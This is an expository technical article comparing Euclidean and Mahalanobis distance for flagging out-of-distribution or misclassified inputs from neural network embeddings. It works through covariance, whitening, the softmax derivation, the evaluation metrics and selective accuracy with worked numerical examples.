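# Euclidean versus Mahalanobis Distance for Flagging Unreliable Inputs in Neural Network Embedding Spaces

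## The two distances and the rejection rule

A neural network classifier returns a label for every input, whether or not the input resembles anything in its training data. A network trained on cats and dogs will label a photograph of a frog "cat" or "dog". *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes the alternative as a model that can answer "I don't know". Engineers can build such a model with little computation by comparing each new input with the training examples, using the numbers the network computes internally, and refusing to answer when the input is too far from all of them. They can add this safeguard to a finished network without retraining it.

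Two distances are commonly used to define "far." Euclidean distance is straight-line distance. Mahalanobis distance rescales each direction by how much the training data vary along it. The two can lead to opposite decisions for the same network and input.

### Embeddings, class means and covariance

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another. An embedding is the list that the network computes for an input, usually at the layer just before the output layer. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) describes an image classifier that turns each picture into an embedding of 512 numbers. The output layer then computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class, and the softmax function converts the sums into probabilities. The largest probability, called the softmax confidence, is the usual baseline for spotting errors.

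It helps to think of an embedding as a point in a space with 512 dimensions. The training set then forms a collection of clouds, roughly one for each class. The centre of a cloud is the class mean, the average embedding of the training examples of that class. Writing $z_i$ for the embedding of example $i$, $y_i$ for its class and $N_c$ for the number of examples in class $c$:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i$$

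A covariance matrix describes the shape of a cloud of points. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, which is the average squared deviation from the mean. Each other entry holds the covariance of two coordinates, which is the average product of their deviations and is large when they tend to rise and fall together.

With many classes there is a choice between one matrix per class and a single matrix for all. The usual choice is the single one, the tied covariance. To estimate it, subtract from each embedding the mean of its own class, then average over all $N$ training examples:

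$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

Without the subtraction, the matrix would mix the spread inside the classes with the gaps between them. Tying can still misstate the spread of individual classes. If two equally large classes have variances of 9 and 1 along some coordinate, the tied variance is 5, too small for the first class and too large for the second. Tying is useful because there is often too little data to estimate a separate matrix for each class. A covariance matrix for 512 coordinates has 131,328 distinct entries, and CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, has only 500 training images per class. A matrix estimated from 500 points in 512 dimensions has no inverse, and Mahalanobis distance requires the inverse.

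### The two formulas

The squared Euclidean distance from an embedding $z$ to the mean of class $c$ adds up the squared differences, coordinate by coordinate:

$$d_E^2(z,c) = (z-\mu_c)^\top(z-\mu_c)$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance puts the inverse of the tied covariance in the middle:

$$d_M^2(z,c) = (z-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

The two formulas differ only in $\Sigma^{-1}$. If every coordinate had variance 1 and no two coordinates were correlated, $\Sigma^{-1}$ would be the identity matrix and the formulas would agree. Taking the square root does not change the order of the inputs, or which ones are rejected if we also take the square root of the threshold.

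With a single coordinate, Mahalanobis distance reduces to the z-score, the number of standard deviations between a value and its mean. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) starts with this case. If the values of one neuron follow a bell curve, about 99.7% of them lie within three standard deviations of the mean, so a monitor could reject anything outside that range. But a monitor that checks neurons one at a time misses unusual combinations of values. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the class mean is at the origin. The embeddings (2, 2) and (2, −2) both pass the one-at-a-time check, and both have a squared Euclidean distance of 8 from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.4 and 40, because the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together in the training data,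 which makes (2, −2) much more unusual than (2, 2). In general, Mahalanobis distance divides the deviation along each principal direction of the training data by the standard deviation in that direction.

If each class forms a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance $\Sigma$, the log density of class $c$ at $z$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2}d_M^2(z,c)$ plus a constant that is the same for every class. Rejecting inputs with a large Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is then equivalent to rejecting inputs that have low density under every class. Euclidean distance has the same justification if the clouds are also round, which is a stronger assumption. The embeddings of a real network may not satisfy either assumption.

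The two distances are on different scales. Over the training set, the average squared Mahalanobis distance from an embedding to its own class mean equals the number of dimensions, 512 in the example above. The average squared Euclidean distance equals the sum of the variances, which could be almost any positive number. A threshold chosen for one distance therefore can't be reused for the other, and a fair comparison requires separate thresholds that reject the same share of inputs.

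Chaudhuri (2020), in *C R Rao and Mahalanobis' distance*, traces Mahalanobis distance to 1920, when Nelson Annandale asked the statistician Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis for help with body measurements of Anglo-Indians living in Calcutta. Mahalanobis gave the measure its standard form in *On the generalized distance in Statistics* (1936). As Orlov explains in *Mahalanobis distance*, it was originally a distance between two normal distributions with a common covariance matrix, so the original measure already used a tied covariance. In 2018 Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to the embeddings of trained classifiers, where earlier detectors had relied on Euclidean distance.

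### The rejection rule

Whichever distance a system uses, the procedure is the same:

1. Run the input through the network and record its embedding $z$.
2. Compute the distance from $z$ to every class mean.
3. Keep the smallest of these distances as the score.
4. Decline to answer if the score exceeds a threshold; otherwise answer.

The threshold should be set using held-out data, meaning examples from the training distribution that were not used to train the network or estimate the means and covariance. Training examples are a poor guide because the means were estimated from them, so they tend to lie closer to the means than new examples do. The simplest method is to set the threshold at the distance below which 95% of the held-out examples fall.

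With labelled held-out data, an engineer can instead choose a threshold to meet a target error rate. Gogulapati fixes a list of candidate thresholds in advance and computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate among the inputs each threshold accepts. The method then selects the threshold that accepts the most inputs while keeping its bound within the target. The guarantee holds only while new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out data. Neither method uses inputs from outside that distribution, so neither limits how many such inputs the system will accept.

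Systems also differ in where the label comes from. In one design the network supplies the label through its output layer, and the distance serves only to accept or reject. Switching from Euclidean to Mahalanobis distance then changes which inputs the system answers but never what it answers, and with rejection turned off the accuracy is identical. (Some systems of this kind, Gogulapati's among them, measure the distance to the mean of the predicted class instead of the nearest mean.)

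In the other design, the system also uses the distance to label the input, assigning it to the class with the nearest mean. For two populations with a common covariance matrix, doing this with Mahalanobis distance is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher derived by a different route in 1936, as Chaudhuri recounts. Changing the distance can change the label in this design, so the two versions may differ in accuracy before they reject any inputs. A reported difference between the distances is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which design produced it.

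### Misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treats two reasons for rejecting an input as separate problems. A misclassified input belongs to one of the training classes but receives the wrong label, like a dog labeled as a cat. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from outside the training distribution, like the frog.

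OOD inputs range from near (similar to the training classes) to far (plainly different). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, applies this distinction to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. It counts photographs of other objects, such as apples and bottles, as near, and handwritten digits, surface textures and scenery as far. ImageNet's 1,000 classes cover too much for similarity of meaning to give a clear line, so the benchmark sorts the OOD collections for ImageNet by how difficult they are for existing detectors. Because "near" on ImageNet depends partly on the methods already tried, it is a less independent test than "near" on CIFAR-10.

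Zhang and colleagues count a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution, since "dog" is still the right label, but *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) lists such altered images among the things that researchers call OOD. The choice affects how useful a rejection is. Any label the network gives the frog is wrong, but it may well label the blurred dog correctly, in which case rejecting the image loses a correct answer.

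A score can be good at catching one kind of bad input and poor at catching the other because the two kinds tend to lie in different places. Suppose two classes lie on a line, with means at 0 and 4 and a standard deviation of 1. An input at 2 is equally likely to belong to either class, so half of all such inputs will receive the wrong label. Yet it lies only two standard deviations from each mean, and about one in twenty ordinary members of either class lies at least that far from its own mean. A distance threshold strict enough to reject it would therefore reject many correct answers too. Softmax confidence, which depends on how the classes compare with each other, would be about 50%, a clear warning. An input at −6 is six standard deviations from the nearest mean, so a distance threshold would easily reject it. But softmax confidence would be almost 100% because the input is so much closer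 to 0 than to 4.

Some OOD inputs land close to the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that a cat-dog classifier may confidently mislabel an airplane that has features which distinguish cats from dogs. Training rewards the network only for separating its own classes, so it may not keep airplanes apart from cats and dogs. If an airplane's embedding falls in the middle of the cat embeddings, both distances will be small and neither will flag it.

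Researchers disagree about how to handle the two problems. Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor's purpose is to catch wrong answers of any origin and that OOD detection is only a proxy for this, because a perfect OOD detector would still accept every error on in-distribution inputs. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, share the goal but doubt that a single score can achieve it. They propose two scores with separate thresholds, one for whether the input is in-distribution and one for whether the label is trustworthy. On that view, a distance could be useful for detecting OOD inputs even if it ranks errors badly.

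### Measuring a rejection rule

Invented counts make the standard measures concrete. Suppose that a test set holds 100 in-distribution inputs, of which the network labels 90 correctly, and 20 OOD inputs. Sort all 120 into three bands by their distance to the nearest class mean:

| Distance | Correct | Misclassified | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70 | 2 | 2 |
| Medium | 17 | 6 | 6 |
| Long | 3 | 2 | 12 |

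Leaving the OOD inputs aside for now, a threshold that rejects the long band declines 5 of the 100 in-distribution inputs, a rejection rate of 5% and a coverage of 95%. Of the 95 accepted inputs, the system gets 87 right, so selective accuracy is 91.6%, up from 90% without rejection, and selective risk is 8.4%. A stricter threshold that also rejects the medium band raises selective accuracy to 97.2% (70 of 72), at a rejection rate of 28%. Neither selective accuracy nor rejection rate is meaningful without the other, since almost any useful score can raise accuracy by rejecting more inputs.

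With the OOD inputs back in the test set and only the long band rejected, the system accepts 103 inputs, including 8 OOD ones. Li, Sha and colleagues count every accepted OOD input as an error, which brings the selective risk to 16 out of 103, or 15.5%. This figure depends on how many OOD inputs the experimenter puts in the test set.

FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the system wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. The threshold above meets that condition and accepts 8 of the 20 OOD inputs, so FPR@95 is 40%. The name is short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", which fits this definition only if "positive" means in-distribution, as it does in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022). Other work, including *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, treats OOD inputs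 as the positive class. Under that convention, the name would literally mean the share of in-distribution inputs rejected when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. Here that share would be more than 28%, because catching 19 of the 20 OOD inputs requires a threshold inside the short band.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad input has a more suspect score than a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The 20 OOD and 100 in-distribution inputs form 2,000 pairs. In 1,572 of them, the OOD input lies in the more distant band. In another 342, both inputs lie in the same band, so each pair counts as half. The AUROC for OOD detection is therefore 1,743 out of 2,000, or 87%. For error detection, the same calculation with the 10 misclassified and 90 correctly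 classified inputs gives 718 out of 900, or 80%. The same score on the same test set thus has two AUROCs, and a paper that reports only the one for OOD detection doesn't show how well the score detects errors.

As Hendrycks and Gimpel note, AUROC is the same whichever group counts as positive, provided that the scores' signs are also flipped. But it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, so two distances with equal AUROCs can still perform differently at the rejection rate a particular system needs, such as 5%. Error AUROCs are also harder to compare when the distance also determines the predicted label, because Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance then produce different errors and each is evaluated on its own set.

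## Why the two distances reject different inputs

The two distances weight the directions of the embedding space differently. Along suitable axes, each squared distance is a sum with one term per axis, and only the weights on the terms differ.

### The sum over principal directions

The tied covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of a $d$-dimensional embedding has $d$ perpendicular principal directions. The $i$-th direction is the unit vector $u_i$, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training embeddings around their class means along that direction. Then $\Sigma = U\Lambda U^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are the $u_i$ and $\Lambda$ is the diagonal matrix of the $\lambda_i$.

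The deviation of an embedding from a class mean has the coordinate $a_i = u_i^\top(z-\mu_c)$ along the $i$-th direction. Switching to these axes only rotates or reflects the space, which leaves every length unchanged, so the squared Euclidean distance is still the sum of the squared coordinates:

$$d_E^2(z,c) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i^2$$

The inverse matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ has the same principal directions, with eigenvalues $1/\lambda_i$. Substituting it into the formula for Mahalanobis distance gives the same sum with each term divided by its eigenvalue:

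$$d_M^2(z,c) = (z-\mu_c)^\top U\Lambda^{-1}U^\top(z-\mu_c) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{a_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Each term is now a squared z-score. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a Mahalanobis distance in one dimension. In the earlier example of two coordinates with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, the principal directions are the two diagonals, with variances 1.8 and 0.2. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) each have a squared deviation of 8 along one diagonal, and dividing by that diagonal's variance gives the 4.4 and 40 found before.

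Averaged over the training examples, the $i$-th direction contributes $\lambda_i$ to the squared Euclidean distance but 1 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, however small $\lambda_i$ is. A few directions with large variance can therefore dominate the Euclidean distance. In the Mahalanobis distance, a large group of directions contributes more than a small group, even if the large group accounts for little of the variance.

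If every eigenvalue equals $\lambda$, then $d_M^2 = d_E^2/\lambda$, so the two distances rank all inputs identically, and thresholds with equal rejection rates reject the same inputs. When the eigenvalues differ, two embeddings at the same Euclidean distance from a mean can differ in squared Mahalanobis distance by a factor of up to $\lambda_1/\lambda_d$, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Dividing each term of $d_M^2$ by $\lambda_i + \varepsilon$ instead of $\lambda_i$ gives a distance between the two, with almost the Mahalanobis ranking when $\varepsilon$ is tiny and almost the Euclidean ranking when $\varepsilon$ is much larger than every eigenvalue.

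### Whitening

Mahalanobis distance is ordinary Euclidean distance in a rescaled space. To get there, rotate the embeddings so that the principal directions become the axes, then divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. The matrix $W = \Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top$ does both. After this step, known as whitening, the deviations from the class means have variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. Since $W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$,

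$$\lVert Wz - W\mu_c\rVert^2 = (z-\mu_c)^\top W^\top W(z-\mu_c) = d_M^2(z,c)$$

An engineer can thus whiten the embeddings and class means once and use Euclidean distance from then on.

Some researchers use "Mahalanobis distance" to mean Euclidean distance after any linear map, as De Vazelhes, Carey and colleagues (2020) do in *metric-learn*, a software package for learning distances from examples. This broader definition includes plain Euclidean distance, where the map is the identity, and distances learned from labelled pairs, which need not involve a covariance matrix.

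Even for a fixed $\Sigma$, the whitening map isn't unique, because rotating the whitened space changes no distances. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that projecting the deviation onto any $d$ linearly independent vectors and summing the squares gives a Mahalanobis distance for some matrix, and that the rescaled eigenvectors are one such set of vectors. Principal directions are useful for comparing the two distances because they are perpendicular, so the Euclidean distance also splits into a sum along them.

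### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a class's embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution with mean (0, 0) and a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 0.2 vertically, so the covariance matrix has eigenvalues 4 and 0.04. An input is valid if it comes from this class, and each distance has a threshold that rejects 5% of valid inputs.

The Mahalanobis threshold is about 2.45, because the sum of two independent squared z-scores exceeds 5.99 in 5% of cases. The Euclidean threshold is about 3.93. With the horizontal coordinate alone it would be 3.92, so the vertical coordinate hardly matters to it. Now consider two inputs, P and Q:

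| Input | Euclidean distance (threshold 3.93) | Mahalanobis distance (threshold 2.45) |
|---|---|---|
| P = (4.5, 0) | 4.5: rejected | 2.25: accepted |
| Q = (0, 1) | 1: accepted | 5: rejected |

P is far from the mean, but valid inputs often lie far from the mean in that direction. Q is much closer to the mean, but it lies in a direction where valid inputs are almost never that far out.

The Euclidean rule accepts everything inside a circle of radius 3.93, with an area of about 48. The Mahalanobis rule accepts everything inside an ellipse that reaches 4.9 to either side but only 0.49 up or down, with an area of about 7.5. Each region holds 95% of the valid inputs, and for a Gaussian cloud the ellipse is the smallest region that does. If bad inputs were scattered evenly over the plane, the Mahalanobis rule would accept less than a sixth as many of them as the Euclidean rule. But if most of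 them landed near P, just outside the circle but inside the ellipse, only the Euclidean rule would reject them.

The rules also reject different valid inputs. They have the same rejection rate, but only about 2.5% of valid inputs fall outside both regions. Each rule rejects roughly another 2.5% that the other accepts, so switching the distance replaces about half of the false alarms with different ones.

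With several classes, the two distances can also disagree about which class mean is nearest. If a second class has the same shape as the first and its mean is at (3, 1), an input at (3, 0) has Euclidean distances of 3 to the original mean and 1 to the new one. Its Mahalanobis distances are 1.5 and 5. Both rules accept the input, but a system that labels by the nearest mean would assign it to the new class under Euclidean distance and to the original class under Mahalanobis distance.

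### Rescaling the embedding without changing the predictions

A network's predictions don't fix the lengths that Euclidean distance measures. Suppose that the output layer computes $w_c^\top z + b_c$ for each class. Multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix $A$, and replace each weight vector $w_c$ by $(A^{-1})^\top w_c$. The new sums are

$$\big((A^{-1})^\top w_c\big)^\top Az + b_c = w_c^\top A^{-1}Az + b_c = w_c^\top z + b_c$$

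so every label and every softmax confidence stays the same. As *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) notes, though, such a change need not preserve Euclidean geometry. It does preserve Mahalanobis distance. The class means become $A\mu_c$ and the tied covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$, and $A$ cancels:

$$\big(A(z-\mu_c)\big)^\top(A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}A(z-\mu_c) = (z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

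In the two-dimensional example, multiplying the vertical coordinate by 10 and dividing the matching output weights by 10 leaves the network's predictions unchanged. The cloud becomes round, with a standard deviation of 2 in both directions. P stays where it was, Q moves to (0, 10), and the Euclidean threshold for rejecting 5% of valid inputs becomes 4.9. The Euclidean rule now accepts P and rejects Q, the opposite of what it did before. The Mahalanobis distances of P and Q are still 2.25 and 5.

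*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that if two networks give identical class probabilities, their embeddings differ only by an invertible linear map. Mahalanobis distance would then be the same in both networks, which is an argument for using it. But the proof requires sufficiently varied weight vectors and more classes than embedding dimensions. A classifier with ten classes and 512 embedding dimensions is far from meeting the second requirement.

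With so few classes, the class probabilities determine much less about the embedding. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out that equal softmax outputs preserve only the differences between the sums for different classes. Ten classes have at most nine independent differences, so an embedding can move within the other 503 dimensions without changing any probability. Two networks could therefore agree on every prediction but have embeddings that differ in those dimensions by more than a linear map, and both distances could then differ between the networks.

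One argument for Euclidean distance is that training doesn't choose the scale of each direction at random. Weight decay, for example, penalizes large weights and so favours some of these equivalent networks over others. The variance along a direction may therefore carry information about what the network learned to use, and Mahalanobis distance divides that information out.

### The same effect in 512 dimensions

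Real embeddings have hundreds of directions, and small changes in many of them can add up. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) split the 512 principal directions of an image classifier's embeddings into the top 9, with about 70% of the variance, and the remaining 503. A simplified version of this split shows what each distance can detect. Suppose valid inputs are Gaussian, with variance 1 in nine directions and 0.01 in the other 503.

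The squared Mahalanobis distance is then a sum of 512 independent squared z-scores. Each has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean 512 and standard deviation $\sqrt{1024} = 32$. For the squared Euclidean distance, a direction with variance $\lambda_i$ contributes a mean of $\lambda_i$ and a variance of $2\lambda_i^2$. The mean is $9 + 5.03 = 14.03$, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{2\,(9\times 1^2 + 503\times 0.01^2)} \approx 4.25$$

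Suppose either that the 503 small variances of the inputs rise by half, from 0.01 to 0.015, or that the nine large variances double. For each case, the table shows the rise in the mean of each squared distance, in units of its standard deviation for valid inputs. It also shows the share of changed inputs that the system would reject if each threshold were set to reject 5% of valid inputs.

| Change | Mahalanobis: rise in mean | Mahalanobis: rejected | Euclidean: rise in mean | Euclidean: rejected |
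|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small variances up by half | 7.9 | almost 100% | 0.6 | about 11% |
| Large variances doubled | 0.3 | about 9% | 2.1 | about 49% |

Raising the small variances adds 0.5 to each of 503 terms in the squared Mahalanobis distance. The total increase is 251.5, while the standard deviation is only 32. The same change adds only 2.5 to the squared Euclidean distance, which can therefore miss it. Doubling the large variances adds 9 to both squared distances. That is a large change for the Euclidean distance but a small one compared with the ordinary variation of the Mahalanobis distance, nearly all of which comes from the 503 other directions. Ren and colleagues describe this failure of the Mahalanobis distance in real networks, where many uninformative directions outweigh a few informative ones.

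The number of dimensions also affects how each rule treats a deviation along a single direction. In 512 dimensions, the Mahalanobis rule rejects an otherwise average input once it deviates by about 7.4 standard deviations along any one direction. The Euclidean rule rejects it at about 3 standard deviations along a high-variance direction, but only at about 28 along a low-variance one. The Mahalanobis rule easily rejected Q, which lay five standard deviations out in the two-dimensional example, but in 512 dimensions it would usually accept a single deviation of that size. The Euclidean rule would reject that deviation along a high-variance direction and accept it along a low-variance one. In high dimensions, Mahalanobis distance is most useful for detecting many small deviations at once.

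Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, tested which pattern real OOD inputs follow in one medical imaging case. They trained a small network to compress and rebuild the embeddings of cell images. For each principal direction of the reconstruction errors, they divided the mean squared error on OOD images by the mean squared error on in-distribution images. The average ratio was 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones. Euclidean distance, which uses a plain sum of squares, would mostly miss that difference, while Mahalanobis distance amplifies it. This result comes from a single pair of datasets and uses reconstruction errors instead of the embeddings themselves. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found that the directions that matter vary from one pretrained model to another, so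 the eigenvalues alone can't determine which distance will work better.

### From Gaussian classes to a softmax layer

Lee and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to prefer Mahalanobis distance. Their argument starts from the fact that Gaussian classes with a tied covariance lead to a softmax classifier.

Let $\pi_c$ be the share of inputs that belong to class $c$, and let the embeddings of that class be Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $c$ given an embedding $z$ is proportional to $\pi_c$ times the density of class $c$ at $z$. The logarithm of that product, leaving out a constant that all classes share, is

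$$\log\pi_c - \tfrac12 (z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

Multiplying out the squared distance gives

$$-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z \;+\; \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z \;-\; \tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c \;+\; \log\pi_c$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. What remains is linear in $z$:

$$P(c\mid z) = \frac{\exp(w_c^\top z + b_c)}{\sum_k \exp(w_k^\top z + b_k)},\qquad w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c,\quad b_c = -\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log\pi_c$$

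This is the form of a softmax output layer. The derivation requires a tied covariance because, if each class had its own matrix, the quadratic term would differ between classes and would not cancel.

The cancelled term, $-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$, also explains why softmax confidence can be high for a remote input. It lowers the density of every class as $z$ moves away from the data, but it is absent from the class probabilities. In the earlier example of two classes on a line with means at 0 and 4, the log-odds in favour of the class at 4 are $4z - 8$, or −32 for the input at −6, so softmax assigns nearly all the probability to the class at 0.

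Lee and colleagues reasoned from this equivalence that the embeddings of a trained softmax classifier "might also follow" Gaussian distributions with a tied covariance. As support, they reported that assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the network's output layer.

### Why the derivation doesn't show that embeddings are Gaussian

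The derivation goes from Gaussian classes to softmax probabilities. Lee and colleagues needed the reverse, which is false. Even among Gaussian models, many different ones give the same class probabilities. Move the two means on the line from 0 and 4 to −2 and 6, and raise the variance from 1 to 2. The log-odds are

$$\frac{6-(-2)}{2}\,z - \frac{6^2-(-2)^2}{2\times 2} = 4z - 8$$

just as before. But an input at −4 is four standard deviations from the nearest mean in the original model and only 1.4 in the new one. A threshold of two standard deviations would reject it in one model and accept it in the other, and no class probability could reveal which model was right. Estimating the means and covariance from the embeddings themselves removes this particular ambiguity. It doesn't make the classes Gaussian.

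The classes could have a different shape and still produce linear log-odds. Stanford's machine learning lecture notes give the example of Poisson distributions, which describe counts. If two equally common classes produce counts with averages of 2 and 8, the log-odds for a count $x$ are $x\log 4 - 6$, which is a straight line. Yet these distributions are skewed, and their variances differ (2 and 8). *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) states that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance are sufficient for linear log-odds, but that other distributions can produce them too.

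Lakkapragada (2026), in *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis*, works out a large group of such distributions. Suppose that the density of each class has the form

$$p(z\mid c) = h(z)\exp\big(\eta_c^\top z - A(\eta_c)\big)$$

where $\eta_c$ is a set of parameters for class $c$ and $A$ makes the total probability equal 1. The factor $h(z)$ is the same for all classes, so it cancels from the log-odds and leaves a linear function of $z$. Gaussian classes with a tied covariance are one case. Poisson and exponential distributions are others, with a different $h$ each time.

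More generally, for any softmax layer and any overall distribution of embeddings $p(z)$, Bayes' rule gives class distributions $p(z\mid c) = p(z)P(c\mid z)/P(c)$ that produce exactly the probabilities the layer computes. So the output layer does not restrict the overall distribution of embeddings, which a system needs to know to recognise an unusual input.

The derivation doesn't favour Mahalanobis over Euclidean distance either. Any softmax layer gives exactly the same class probabilities as a Gaussian model in which each class $c$ has its mean at the weight vector $w_c$, variance 1 in every direction, and a class share proportional to $\exp(b_c + \tfrac12\lVert w_c\rVert^2)$. One could cite this to justify Euclidean distance, measured from the weight vectors instead of the class means.

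The matching accuracy that Lee and colleagues reported is also weak evidence, because a wrong Gaussian model can still label inputs well. Lakkapragada simulated two classes from exponential distributions, which are strongly skewed, and fitted several classifiers. Linear discriminant analysis, which assumes Gaussian classes with a tied covariance, reached 68.9% accuracy, and a model with the correct distributions reached 69.2%. On Poisson data, both reached 82.2%. The wrong assumption had a clearer effect on the predicted probabilities. On the exponential data, the average gap between predicted probability and observed accuracy was 5.8 percentage points for linear discriminant analysis and 2.4 for the correct model. Labeling accuracy depends on where the boundary between the classes lies, so it barely tests how the density falls off away from the data, which is what a rejection rule depends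 on.

The gap widens in high dimensions. In a 512-dimensional embedding space, the whitened means of ten classes span at most nine dimensions. An input's deviation in the other 503 adds the same amount to its squared distance from every class mean, so it has no effect on the class probabilities. Even if the Gaussian model were true, the squared Mahalanobis distance would average 512, with 503 of that coming from dimensions that don't affect the class probabilities. Kamoi and Kobayashi reached a similar conclusion from experiments, attributing the success of Mahalanobis distance to information that the network doesn't use for classification.

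Kamoi and Kobayashi also gave a reason to doubt the tied covariance. A softmax layer scores an embedding by its inner product with each weight vector, which depends heavily on the angle between them. The classes therefore tend to spread outwards from the origin, each stretched in its own direction. Kamoi and Kobayashi showed this pattern in a network trained on handwritten digits with a two-dimensional embedding, where the ellipses of the tied covariance fitted the classes poorly.

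Averaging over such classes can remove the differences in variance between directions that Mahalanobis distance is meant to use. If one class has variances of 4 and 0.04, as in the two-dimensional example, and an equally large second class has variances of 0.04 and 4, the tied variances are 2.02 in both directions. Mahalanobis distance then gives the same ranking as Euclidean distance. Q is five standard deviations from the first class under that class's own covariance, but only 0.7 under the tied covariance.

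A rejection rule can still work when the embeddings are not Gaussian. If the threshold comes from held-out data, the rule still rejects the intended share of valid inputs. A threshold calculated from the Gaussian formula, like the 2.45 above, may reject a different share. Without the Gaussian model, the inputs with the largest Mahalanobis distance also may not be the least likely under the training distribution.

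## What the choice does to accuracy and rejection rates

In the earlier two-dimensional example, a Euclidean threshold of 3.93 and a Mahalanobis threshold of 2.45 each rejected 5% of valid inputs. With the thresholds swapped, the Mahalanobis rule rejects about 0.04% of valid inputs and the Euclidean rule about 22%. In the 512-dimensional example, the squared thresholds that reject 5% of valid inputs are about 22 for Euclidean distance and 566 for Mahalanobis distance. Swapping those would make the Mahalanobis rule reject everything and the Euclidean rule accept every valid input.

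*ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) compared the two distances on embeddings from CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions. It set a separate threshold for each distance so that both accepted 95% of in-distribution images. With CIFAR-10 as the training distribution, Euclidean distance accepted 64% of near-OOD images and Mahalanobis distance accepted 35%. With ImageNet, both accepted 80%, although Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC (64% versus 60%).

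### The accuracy identity

For misclassified inputs, the quantity to compare at a fixed rejection rate is selective accuracy. Let $a$ be the accuracy on all inputs, $\rho$ the rejection rate, $a_{\text{acc}}$ the selective accuracy, and $a_{\text{rej}}$ the accuracy that the system would have had on the inputs it rejected. Every correct answer is either accepted or rejected, so

$$a = (1-\rho)\,a_{\text{acc}} + \rho\,a_{\text{rej}}$$

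Overall accuracy equals coverage times selective accuracy, plus the rejection rate times the accuracy on rejected inputs. Rearranging gives the gain from rejection:

$$a_{\text{acc}} - a = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,(a - a_{\text{rej}})$$

Selective accuracy rises only if the rejected inputs are wrong more often than average. Being unusual is not enough.

Suppose a network makes 100 errors on 1,000 inputs, and two rules each reject 50 inputs. Rule A catches 30 errors and rule B catches 10. Rejecting 50 inputs at random would catch about 5.

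| Rule | Errors rejected | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy on rejected inputs | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 40% | 880/950 = 92.6% |
| B | 10 | 40 | 80% | 860/950 = 90.5% |
| Random | 5 | 45 | 90% | 855/950 = 90.0% |

A rule that caught only 2 errors in 50 rejections would lower selective accuracy to 89.7%. If all 50 rejections were errors, selective accuracy would still reach only 94.7%, so differences between distances are bound to look small at low rejection rates.

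Without a fixed rejection rate, rule B could look better than rule A because it rejected more inputs. If it rejected 300 inputs and caught 54 errors, its selective accuracy would be 93.4%, higher than rule A's, but only 18% of its rejections would be errors, compared with 60% for rule A. *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (Hasan, Abdar and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim as rejecting as few inputs as possible while keeping accuracy high.

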